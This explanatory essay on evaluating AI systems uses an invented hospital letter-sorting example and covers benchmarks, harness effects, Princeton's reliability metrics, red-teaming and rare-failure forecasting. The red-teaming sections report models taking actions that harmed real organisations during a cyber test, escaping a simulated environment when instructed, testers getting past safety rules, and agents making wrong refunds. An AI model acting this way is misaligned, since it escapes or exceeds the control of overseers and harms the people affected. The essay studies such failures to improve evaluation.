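A model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 50% chance when the difficulty is 2. The method treats the difficulties as a sample from a wider population, which lets evaluators draw conclusions about questions outside the benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry, it gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy to simpler calculations, but with narrower intervals. It requires more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

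Chemistry questions had especially high estimated difficulty for the 22 models. The difficulty labels that the question writers assigned were only weakly related to these estimates, so either different questions are hard for people and models or the labels were wrong. This is a reason for the hospital not to build its test only from letters that staff consider tricky.

The other two benchmarks were BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, and Global-MMLU Lite, which covers several languages. On BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% both on questions about small tables of data and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. However, they were more consistent across attempts at the same question on the table task than on the logic task, a difference that only repeated runs can reveal.

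None of these methods can turn an exam score into a miss rate for the hospital's letters. Generalised accuracy covers questions similar to those in the benchmark, and somebody still has to judge whether the letters are similar enough.

### When a good score misleads

A benchmark's answer key may be wrong. In Tau-bench, which tests AI agents on customer service work, 24 of the 50 airline tasks were faulty. If the key rejected the correct action in all 24, a perfect agent would score 52%, and an agent could score higher only by matching the key's errors. Faulty keys also distort measurements of how well an agent predicts its own failures, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key marks it wrong. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the group behind the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, reports that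 nearly all agents did better on this measure once the researchers used only tasks with verified answers.

A score also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model its tasks and controls what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it with two harnesses in September 2026. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, a "provider adapter", preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results at four reasoning settings.

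| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Points added by the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The effort setting made a large difference with the standard harness but hardly any with the adapter. More reasoning also made the test cheaper, because the model finished the games in fewer moves. With the standard harness, the cost fell from about $48,000 at medium effort to about $26,000 at maximum. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, put the 99.9% in its opening paragraph.

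The gap remained in the next version. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with the adapter. With the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That is less than 8 points above GPT-6 Astra's score on the standard harness, a far smaller gain than either version got from the adapter.

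The adapter behind the earlier result let the model reuse its own work but didn't solve the puzzles for it, so *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) gives the harness too much credit. Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. A researcher comparing models may want the same harness for all of them, while a buyer needs the score for the configuration on offer. The hospital should test the letter sorter through the software its staff will use, with the same settings, because a supplier's demonstration may give the model more time or context.

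Some benchmarks stop being useful within months. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. The problems were revised in between, so the two scores don't come from exactly the same test, but a change this large still shows that models became much better at such problems. A saturated test can no longer show which of the best models is better. If every supplier's model scores 97% on a medical exam, the hospital has to choose between them on other grounds. A low score from a year ago is also poor evidence of what current models can't do.

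Finally, a system can do well in one hospital and badly in another. An early example is a model that Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals were already using it widely when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). They measured how often the model gave a higher risk score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. Random guessing would do this 50% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but they found 63%.

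The model raised an alert in 18% of 38,455 hospital stays, yet missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about one alert in eight concerned a patient who had it. Part of the gap between Epic's figure and the Michigan results may exist because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently, but that wouldn't have helped a hospital that relied on Epic's figure. Epic later revised the model, so these results are not a guide to the current product. They are still a good reason for the invented hospital to test on its own letters, even if the supplier has excellent results from elsewhere.

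### NIST's draft guidance and the objections to it

Much of this advice also appears in *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2), a draft that NIST released on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments until 31 March, describes the draft as a voluntary three-part guide to choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It is mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or assess AI systems. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective, but considers them particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money.

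The Princeton University researchers objected that current benchmark evaluations measure capability almost exclusively. They wanted NIST to make reliability a separate objective, require repeated runs, and have evaluators report the worst failures alongside the average. They also wanted anyone making claims about a system to state whether a person will check its work, since 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but not for a system that acts alone. They acknowledged that the draft already mentioned worst-case behaviour, repeated trials and item-level results, so the dispute is partly about emphasis, which matters because a busy evaluator may well skip anything that looks optional.

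NFHA and 17 other civil society groups objected that an evaluation can follow the draft carefully and still miss discrimination. They asked for results broken down by legally protected groups, such as race, sex and disability, and for new benchmarks in fields such as housing, lending and healthcare. The first request is right for the hospital but would take a lot of data. If a tenth of urgent letters concern patients from one minority group, a final set of 299 contains about 30 of them. If the system missed none of those 30, the hospital could be 95% confident only that the miss rate for that group is below about 10%. To support the 1% limit for the group, it would need 299 urgent letters about those patients, which would take about 18 months to arrive. The hospital could combine results with similar hospitals, or keep human review for the group until it has enough evidence, as the NICE committee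 wanted for patients with black or brown skin.

In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), the Box Commons asked NIST to address the use of published results in certification, regulatory compliance and insurance, where the people using them often lack technical training. An insurer who sees "90%" may not ask which harness produced it or whether the questions were independent. A short statement of what the score doesn't cover would help such readers more than extra precision would.

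The International Network's guide, published in July, still built on the January draft of AI 800-2. NIST has also extended its guidance to other kinds of evaluation. In November it opened a separate draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift studies measure how much better people can do a task with an AI system than without it.

### Testing on hidden data

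NIST has also begun to run tests on data that model developers can't see. NIST (2026) set out the plan for its AITE programme in July, and the schedule in *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* gave August as the start of testing. Organisations submit a dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the models in a closed environment. The first three tasks involve analysing images or video in quantum science, genomics and public safety. At launch, the programme had three tests and results from one model, but NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests.

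Hidden data makes contamination much less likely, and a neutral tester has no product to sell. NIST plans to publish each model's name, dataset, task, metric, score and uncertainty. But NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warns against expecting similar performance on new data or tasks while the programme has so few datasets and tasks. A good genomics score there would therefore give the hospital no reason to expect the model to sort letters well.

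Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in a test. NIST treats submitted data as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material, so readers of the results can't go through the questions as the International Network advises. If half the answers were wrong, as in tau-bench's airline set, outside researchers would have little chance of noticing. They also couldn't tell whether the hidden cases resembled their own. Publishing everything would expose the test to contamination, but the tester can release a few sample items, let an independent expert inspect the rest in confidence, and publish old items when it replaces them.

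The hospital faces the same choice on a small scale. It shouldn't show the supplier its final set of letters before the test, but a supplier whose system fails should be able to challenge the grading. The hospital can show the supplier the anonymised letters that the system apparently got wrong and let a consultant who took no part in the original grading decide any dispute. It then has to replace those letters with new ones before testing the supplier's next version.

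## Testing whether the system works every time and under changed conditions

Suppose two AI agents each score 50% on the same benchmark. The first always solves the same half of the tasks, while the second has a 50% chance of solving any given task on each attempt. Only the first agent's failures are predictable enough to plan around. Testers can't distinguish the two agents from a single run of the benchmark, so they have to run every task several times.

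Rabanser and colleagues calculate an outcome consistency score from the repeated runs. If *p* is the share of runs in which the agent solves a task, the score is the average over all tasks of

(2*p* − 1)²

For the first agent, *p* is 1 on half the tasks and 0 on the other half. Both values give a consistency score of 1, so that is its overall score. For the second agent, *p* is 0.5 on every task, so its score is 0. In a real test with five runs per task, the second agent would score higher, about 0.2 on average, because five runs can't split evenly. An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy.

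An agent with a high success rate on single runs can still be unreliable over repeated use. If it has a 90% chance of success on each run and the runs are independent, its chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Researchers write the chance that all *k* attempts succeed as pass^*k*. A supplier may prefer to quote pass@*k*, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, which for this agent is practically 100% after eight attempts. Pass@*k* is suitable when somebody can check the attempts and keep the best, as a programmer might with several drafts of a program, but not when a hospital uses the agent to sort each letter once. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting pass^*k*.

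### Consistency, robustness, predictability and bounded harm

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how engineers judge reliability in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car-making, and found four concerns that recur under different names. They turned these into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1. The measures cover ordinary variation and accidental faults but not deliberate attacks.

**Consistency** applies to how an agent works as well as whether it succeeds. Two measures compare its actions across runs, one by the kinds of action and the other by their order. A third compares cost and time. An agent that uses 1,000 tokens (the units of text that suppliers charge for) on one run and 50,000 on the next is hard to budget for, even if both answers are right.

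**Robustness** is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. The researchers calculate it separately for reworded instructions, for changes in the format of data and tools, and for faults in the tools. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The ratio is too coarse for a system that rarely fails. If rewording raised the hospital system's miss rate from 1% to 2% of urgent letters, twice as many patients would end up in the wrong queue, but the robustness score would be 0.99. The hospital should compare miss rates instead.

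**Predictability** concerns the agent's stated confidence, a number from 0 to 100 that the researchers asked for after each task. (This is different from the statistical confidence in the hospital's claim.) Calibration is whether stated confidence matches results. For example, a well-calibrated agent is right on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80%. Discrimination is whether confidence separates successes from failures. The researchers score it the way the Michigan team scored Epic's sepsis model, by how often a success had higher confidence than a failure, so guessing would give 0.5.

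An agent can be well calibrated but bad at distinguishing its successes from its failures. Suppose two agents each solve 70 tasks out of 100. Agent A reports 70% confidence on every task. Agent B reports 95% on the 70 it solved and 30% on the 30 it failed. A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence reports don't help anyone decide which results to check. B's calibration score is lower, at 0.88, but checking its results below 50% confidence would find every failure. The researchers' overall predictability score is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result, with a success counting as 1 and a failure as 0. It gives A 0.79 and B 0.97, correctly ranking B higher.

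The researchers define **safety** narrowly, as bounded harm. They measure how often an agent breaks a rule, such as a requirement to verify a customer's identity, and how severe the violations are. A minor violation has a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a severe one 1. To calculate the safety score, they multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average weight of the violations, then subtract the result from 1.

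The researchers average the first three dimensions into an overall reliability score but leave safety out, because good results elsewhere could offset a rare disaster. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. They treat any decline in safety as a separate limit. This is sensible but doesn't go far enough, because the safety score is also an average. The agent in their example would score 0.99, and deleting a live database would count only four times as much as a minor slip. The hospital should read every serious violation individually.

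### The experiment

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. They also used tau-bench's airline tasks, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. Because the answer key for the airline tasks was faulty, they kept only the 26 that other researchers had checked.

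The researchers ran each task five times under the same conditions. Where possible, they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. Results can still vary, partly because computers round numbers slightly differently when a server is busy. The researchers warn that agents may be less reliable at the higher temperatures that sometimes give the best accuracy.

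They then had another model, GPT-4o, write five rewordings of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. A person should check such rewordings because they can change the task. In one published example, a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands became a question about the population of Paris, which removed a step.

To test how the agent handles faults, the researchers gave each call to a tool or outside service a 20% chance of failing. Three quarters of the faults were timeouts, server errors or refusals because of too many requests. In their pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, before the agent receives an error. All three retries fail about 10% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so an error reaches the agent on only about 2% of calls.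 The most misleading fault, an empty response, made up 2% of faults and would reach the agent about once in 2,400 calls.

### What the researchers found

Over roughly 24 months of model releases, overall reliability rose much less than accuracy. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy on GAIA rose from 52.5% to 76.2%, but reliability rose only from 0.78 to 0.82, according to Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google. The gains on tau-bench were larger. The table shows three models' tau-bench results, from Princeton University's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

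| Model | Released | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Safety (not in overall score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Predictability accounts for about five-sixths of the rise in overall reliability from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, but part of that may only reflect higher accuracy. An agent that reported 90% confidence on every task would score 0.35 for predictability if it solved 20% of tasks and 0.83 if it solved 80%, without getting any better at recognising its failures. Those figures are close to the real ones. Higher accuracy may also partly explain the better calibration that the researchers found in recent models, since an overconfident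 agent becomes better calibrated when its accuracy rises to match its confidence.

Discrimination is a better test than calibration of whether stated confidence is informative, and progress on it was uneven. Discrimination scores on tau-bench rose from 0.41 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.72 for GPT-5.5. But Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026, scored 0.81 for calibration and only 0.52 for discrimination. Checking this agent's least confident answers would catch hardly more errors than checking the same number at random.

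Outcome consistency, averaged over the two benchmarks, ranged from 0.55 to 0.87 in the study results published in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. In *New Paper*, an earlier essay about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave a range of 30% to 75%, but the formula behind it mistakenly gave a task 0 whenever the runs disagreed, even if the agent succeeded four times out of five. The corrected formula gives such a task 0.36.

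A highly consistent agent can still perform poorly. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the weakest agent solved only 12.9% of the tasks but had an outcome consistency of 0.84, as high as any other agent's. The researchers also found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of attempting a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order.

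Faults in tools made little difference on GAIA, where 14 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 for fault robustness. This is weak evidence of robustness because few errors reached the agents. Rewording mattered more, with scores from 0.66 to 1.00. The researchers suggest that wording affects results more on GAIA than on tau-bench because a slight misreading can start an agent on a completely different web search, whereas tau-bench's airline agent can take only a few actions.

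Newer models broke fewer rules. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one in 64% of its tau-bench runs and GPT-5.5 in 6%, though GPT-5.5's violations had an average weight of 0.6, between medium and severe. The most common violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund. Princeton University noted in its comment to NIST that accuracy scores alone would not have revealed these violations. The researchers had to examine the full record of each conversation.

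The researchers also found faults in their own test. Agents could find GAIA's answers in a file on the test computer or in copies online, which would have made them look accurate and consistent. A missing software component had made every spreadsheet task fail, and an agent that always fails a task counts as perfectly consistent on it. They fixed these problems before publishing the final results.

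In late November 2026, the tracker still covered the same 15 agents. It listed Claude Opus 4.8 as untested and had no results for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra. The study is good evidence that accuracy and reliability can improve at different rates, but it doesn't show how reliable the best current models are.

### Objections to separate reliability scores

Rabanser and colleagues reject the objection that reliability scores are redundant, because two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different patterns. They acknowledge that a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, but current agents don't reach 100% accuracy on realistic tasks. In the essay, they accept that unpredictable failures might stop mattering if accuracy reached 99.9% to 99.999%, but they doubt that agents based on language models are on track for that.

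The objection is stronger than this reply makes it seem, at least against the consistency score. An agent with 50% accuracy can score anywhere from 0 to 1. With 90% accuracy the lowest possible score is 0.64, and with 99% it is 0.96. For a system near the hospital's 1% limit, the best and worst patterns of failure therefore get almost the same score.

The pattern of failures still matters to the hospital, though random failures may be easier to deal with. Suppose the system misses 1% of urgent letters and wrongly marks 5% of routine ones as urgent, all at random. The hospital could sort every letter twice and have staff read those that got two different grades. Both runs would miss the same urgent letter only about once in five years, and staff would read roughly 3,650 letters a year, or 9% of the total. If the system always missed the same 1%, a second run would catch none of them. The hospital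 can use this method because sorting a letter twice is harmless, but an airline couldn't let an agent issue every refund twice to see whether the amounts matched.

Variation can also be useful. A writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be consistent but useless, and an agent that can solve a task in several ways may cope better with obstacles. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and let each organisation weight the measures or leave some out. A supplier could then choose weights that favour its product, so the buyer should set them before seeing any results. The researchers likewise chose their measures before running their experiments.

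The researchers concede that two benchmarks are a narrow sample, and they used only one harness for each. The choice of benchmark makes a large difference. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its consistency as 0.84 on tau-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, so an organisation can't assume that either figure would hold for its own work.

They also concede that the safety results depend on the judgement of a language model, GPT-4o, which identified the violations and graded their severity. They want to add measures that people have checked. Until then, the large fall in violations since 2024 is more trustworthy than small differences between recent models. For example, GPT-5.5 broke rules slightly more often than GPT-5.2, but the difference means very little with only 26 tasks and an imperfect judge.

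Reliability could be improving fast even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. The essay notes that a straight line through the results would reach 100% within three years. The researchers don't expect this, because they think each tenfold reduction in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before. An organisation buying a system now can't make much use of either forecast and needs to measure that system.

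### A test plan for the referral letters

Suppose the system in the invented example also looks up each patient's record in a hospital database before it grades the letter. The hospital could run these five tests, whose numbers are all invented.

| Test | What the hospital does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats | Sorts the 299 urgent letters in the final set, and 300 routine ones, five times each | A letter gets different grades on different runs |
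| Rewordings | Has a doctor write three new versions of 100 urgent letters | The system marks any version routine |
| Missing pages | Removes a page from each of 100 urgent letters | The system marks the letter routine |
| Failed database | Takes 100 letters that are urgent only because of something in the patient's record, and makes the lookup fail | The system marks the letter routine |
| Cases for a person | Submits 100 letters outside the operating conditions, such as handwritten letters and letters about children | The system grades the letter instead of passing it to staff |

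Repeating the test takes little extra work because the consultants have already graded the letters. The hospital should decide beforehand that only the first run counts towards the 1% limit. Five runs of the same 299 letters provide less evidence than one run of 1,495 different letters, since the same difficult letters come up each time. Five runs may also be too few to expose an unstable result. If the system has a 10% chance of missing a particular letter on each run, there is only a 41% chance that it will miss it at least once in five runs. The hospital could run the letters closest to the borderline 20 or 30 times.

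Rewordings should reflect how family doctors write. One version might say "PR bleeding" instead of "rectal bleeding", and another might move the worrying symptom from the first line to the end of a page of test results. A second doctor should confirm that each version is still as urgent as the original. The hospital should also test letters with the symptom that made them urgent removed. If the system still marks such a letter urgent, it may be reacting to something irrelevant, such as a practice's template. Pan and colleagues count a right answer reached by unsound reasoning as a failure, and in this case the system could miss an urgent letter that doesn't use that template.

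When a letter is missing pages, the system can mark it urgent if the remaining pages clearly describe an urgent case. Otherwise it should pass the letter to staff, because the missing pages could contain important information.

**Database faults** should include those that produce no error message, which were rare in the Princeton experiment. Software can detect a timeout, but an empty response may look like a patient with no medical history. The hospital should try each kind of fault on every letter in this test rather than choosing faults at random. It should also shut the database down for an hour and check that the waiting letters reach either the system or a person afterwards.

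**Cases for a person** include letters that fall within the operating conditions but are hard to judge. The supplier may propose that staff reread the letters for which the system reports low confidence. Suppose the system misses 20 urgent letters a year and staff reread the 15% of letters with the lowest confidence. They will find about 3 of the 20 if confidence is unrelated to mistakes, but may find most of them if confidence tends to be lower on mistakes. The final set won't show which is true, because a system near the 1% limit would miss only about three of the set's 299 urgent letters. The hospital would need to collect more mistakes, for example by running the system on a larger set of deliberately difficult letters and checking the confidence reported for each miss.

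If the system handles 100 test letters without a failure, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3%. That may be enough for an uncommon condition. If one letter in 50 arrives with a page missing, about 40 urgent letters a year are affected. Even if the system marked 3% of those as routine, it would add only about one miss a year to the 20 that the hospital's limit allows. If a scanner fault caused one letter in five to lose a page, the same 3% would add 12 misses a year, and the hospital would do better to repair the scanner than to test more letters.

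## Searching for rare and serious failures

Suppose the letter-sorting system in the invented example has an unknown fault that makes it mark an urgent letter as routine whenever the family doctor has pasted in an older letter ending "routine follow-up". About one urgent letter in 1,000 contains such a passage, so the hospital receives two a year. A random test of 299 urgent letters has about a one-in-four chance of including at least one. If 100 hospitals buy the system, the fault will send about 200 patients a year to the wrong queue.

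A random test includes each kind of case about as often as it occurs in real use, so it is suitable for estimating an overall miss rate but poor for finding rare failures. Pan and colleagues recommend testing representative conditions first, then deliberately probing the boundaries where failures become more likely or more severe. For example, an experienced clerk might think to test pasted-in letters within an hour.

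### Planning a red-team test

A red-team test is a search for inputs or situations that make a system fail. Its results depend heavily on who searches, what they can see and how long they have, so the hospital should write these down before it starts. Here is an invented example of such a plan.

| Part of the plan | What the hospital writes |
|---|---|
| Harm sought | An urgent letter marked routine, where the delay could kill the patient |
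| Testers' skill | A family doctor, a clerk who has sorted letters for ten years and a software engineer |
| Access | The software that staff will use, its prompt and logs, and made-up patient records, but no live bookings |
| Time | 80 hours of work |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 80 hours, or at once if a test affects a real patient |
| Record | Every attempt, successful or not, with the letter, system version, result and time spent |

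Naming the harm keeps testers from collecting whatever is easiest to produce, such as an oddly worded explanation of a correct grade.

Testers often lack the access they need. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside testers have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Some of the most severe risks may arise earlier, while the developer is using the model internally, and many depend on the controls around the model. Apollo wants outside testers to have the same access as employees. It would benefit from this change because it is trying to become such a tester, but its point about controls applies to the hospital too. The team should also find out whether staff would notice a letter in the wrong queue.

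Testers who stop at the first failure they find will miss any others. Running out of ideas isn't a reliable sign that they should stop either, because they may just be tired. If the hospital sets a fixed number of hours for testing, it can compare two versions of a system, as long as equally skilled testers examine both.

According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's testers took minutes to find a general way past the safety rules of one generation of models and several hours for a later one, a roughly 40-fold improvement. Every system still had a weakness they could exploit. These times measure how much work an attacker of similar skill would need, but not how many attackers there are or how often they would succeed.

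The record has to include unsuccessful attempts, because three serious failures in ten attempts are much more worrying than three in 5,000.

### From one failure to a failure rate

After finding the fault with pasted-in letters, the hospital's testers still don't know how often it causes a miss. They can estimate this by searching last year's 2,000 urgent letters for similar passages. Finding two would mean about two misses a year, while finding 100 would mean the fault affects 5% of urgent letters, five times the hospital's limit. Before counting, they should confirm the cause by changing one feature of the letter at a time, because if the system is reacting to the letter's length instead, they will count the wrong letters.

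The testers' own success rate can't replace this count, because they choose their attempts in order to succeed. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the task that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). However, AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. The result is strong evidence of a serious problem, but it can't be used to estimate how often a customer asking for help with a spreadsheet would encounter it.

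Even within one test, the success rate depends on which runs are counted. AISI later instructed models to try to escape from a simulated closed environment. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded 45% of the time in the least protected environment, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This figure covers only the attempts that the model carried out, so it measures how likely an attempt is to succeed once the model has started it. The model refused in 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in that environment, the instruction led to an escape in about 16% of all runs there.

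Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a deliberate search can turn up behaviour too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss common behaviour if testers look in the wrong place. A red-team test that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence of a low failure rate.

### Accelerated testing

Accelerated testing makes failures happen sooner than they would in ordinary use. Testers can raise the number of tasks, the difficulty of the inputs or the stress in the environment. Pan and colleagues describe these three methods, based on work by Hong, Lian and colleagues. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021), by Hong, Lian and colleagues, adapted older reliability methods to AI.

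| What the testers raise | What the hospital could do | What it must know to estimate a real-use rate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | Replay a year's letters overnight | Whether any failures depend on time passing |
| Difficulty of inputs | Test many letters that contradict themselves or mention the main symptom only in an attachment | How common each kind of letter is |
| Stress in the environment | Send a week's letters in an hour | How often such a load occurs, and for how long |

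Raising the number of tasks distorts the results least, because a fast replay gives the system the same letters as a slow one. Hong and colleagues suggest measuring an algorithm's use by how many times it runs instead of by calendar time. But some faults appear only after time has passed. The bug that made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning affected only sessions idle for over an hour, so a fast replay would have missed it.

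Harder inputs produce more failures per test, and the hospital has to correct for this. In the invented results below, the hospital tested equal numbers of three kinds of urgent letter.

| Kind of urgent letter | Share of urgent letters in real use | Miss rate in the test | Contribution to the real miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 0.4% | 0.38% |
| Main symptom only in an attachment | 3% | 5% | 0.15% |
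| Contradicts itself | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |

The system missed about 8.5% of the letters in the test, but the estimated rate in real use is only 0.73%, or about 15 letters a year. That estimate depends heavily on how common each kind of letter is. If 3% of urgent letters contradicted themselves instead of 1%, it would rise to about 1.1%, above the hospital's limit. The hospital should therefore count the letters of each kind in a random sample from its archive. It should take the test letters from the archive too, because a doctor who invents a contradictory letter may make it more confusing than any real one. The miss rates are also estimates, so the hospital has to include their uncertainty in the overall estimate.

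Results from tests that stress a system beyond anything in real use are harder to interpret. Engineers who test electronic parts at high temperatures often know roughly how heat speeds up wear, so they can convert the results to normal temperatures. No comparable rule exists for a letter sorter at 50 times its normal load. If it loses 2% of letters under that load, it might lose 0.04% normally or none at all.

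Such a test is still useful. Pan and colleagues include among its aims checking that people can detect a failure, contain it and recover from it. If the overloaded system loses letters and no alarm sounds, the hospital has found a problem to repair, even if it doesn't know how often the problem would occur. Conditions can also occur together, such as a long letter arriving during a database fault (the previous section tested these separately). Five conditions with three levels each have 243 combinations. Pan and colleagues recommend experimental designs that choose a small set spread widely across the possibilities.

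### Forecasting rare behaviour from a smaller sample

Developers of language models have a harder version of the hospital's problem. They may test a few thousand queries before a release, and the public then sends billions. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to forecast how models would behave at that larger scale.

A model can answer the same query differently each time, so their method measures a query's elicitation probability, the chance that any one answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that looked harmless when tested once may have an elicitation probability of one in 1,000. These probabilities show testers how close the model is to failing, even if it hasn't failed yet.

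The highest probability in a sample tends to rise as the sample grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an unusually risky query. Jones and colleagues found that this rise often follows a regular pattern. The invented numbers below illustrate it.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Its logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.1% | −3 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1% | −2 |
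| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.6% | −1.33 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 13% | −0.89 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 queries shrinks the logarithm to two-thirds of its size. The forecast assumes that every further tenfold increase again leaves two-thirds of the previous value. More exactly, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

and assume that, for the highest scores, the score exceeded by one query in *n* satisfies

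ln(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*

They estimate *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores in the sample and extend the line to larger *n*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many kinds of data, though not all.

To check the forecasts against measured values, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample. Underestimates are the more dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is.

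The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of roughly 3,000 or more on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the errors were small in absolute terms.

The researchers also set up a model with 100,000 different prompts and gave it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were wrong by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the sample had made the bad choice the more likely one. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what a model does when it can act.

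None of these experiments forecast more than a thousandfold increase in scale, and all assumed that later queries would resemble the sample. Measuring small probabilities can also take many runs of each query. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to estimate these probabilities more directly from a model's internal activity, and suggests using the results in forecasts like these. A supplier could try this, but a hospital that sees only the outputs "urgent" or "routine" could not.

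The method would also miss the fault with pasted-in letters. The system always fails on those letters, but the fault doesn't make failure more likely on other letters, so a sample without a pasted-in letter would contain no rising probabilities that could reveal it.

### Estimating what the searchers missed

The hospital can have two teams search for failures independently to estimate how many remain undiscovered. Biologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. In this invented example, team A finds 40 different failures and team B finds 30, including 12 that team A also found.

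Team B found 12 of team A's 40 failures, or 30%. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 30 failures are also about 30% of the total. The estimated total is therefore

40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams found 58 different failures (40 + 30 − 12), which leaves about 42 of the estimated 100 unseen. Chance alone makes this estimate rough. If the total really is 100, the teams will usually have between 8 and 16 failures in common. An overlap of 8 would give an estimate of 150, and an overlap of 16 would give 75.

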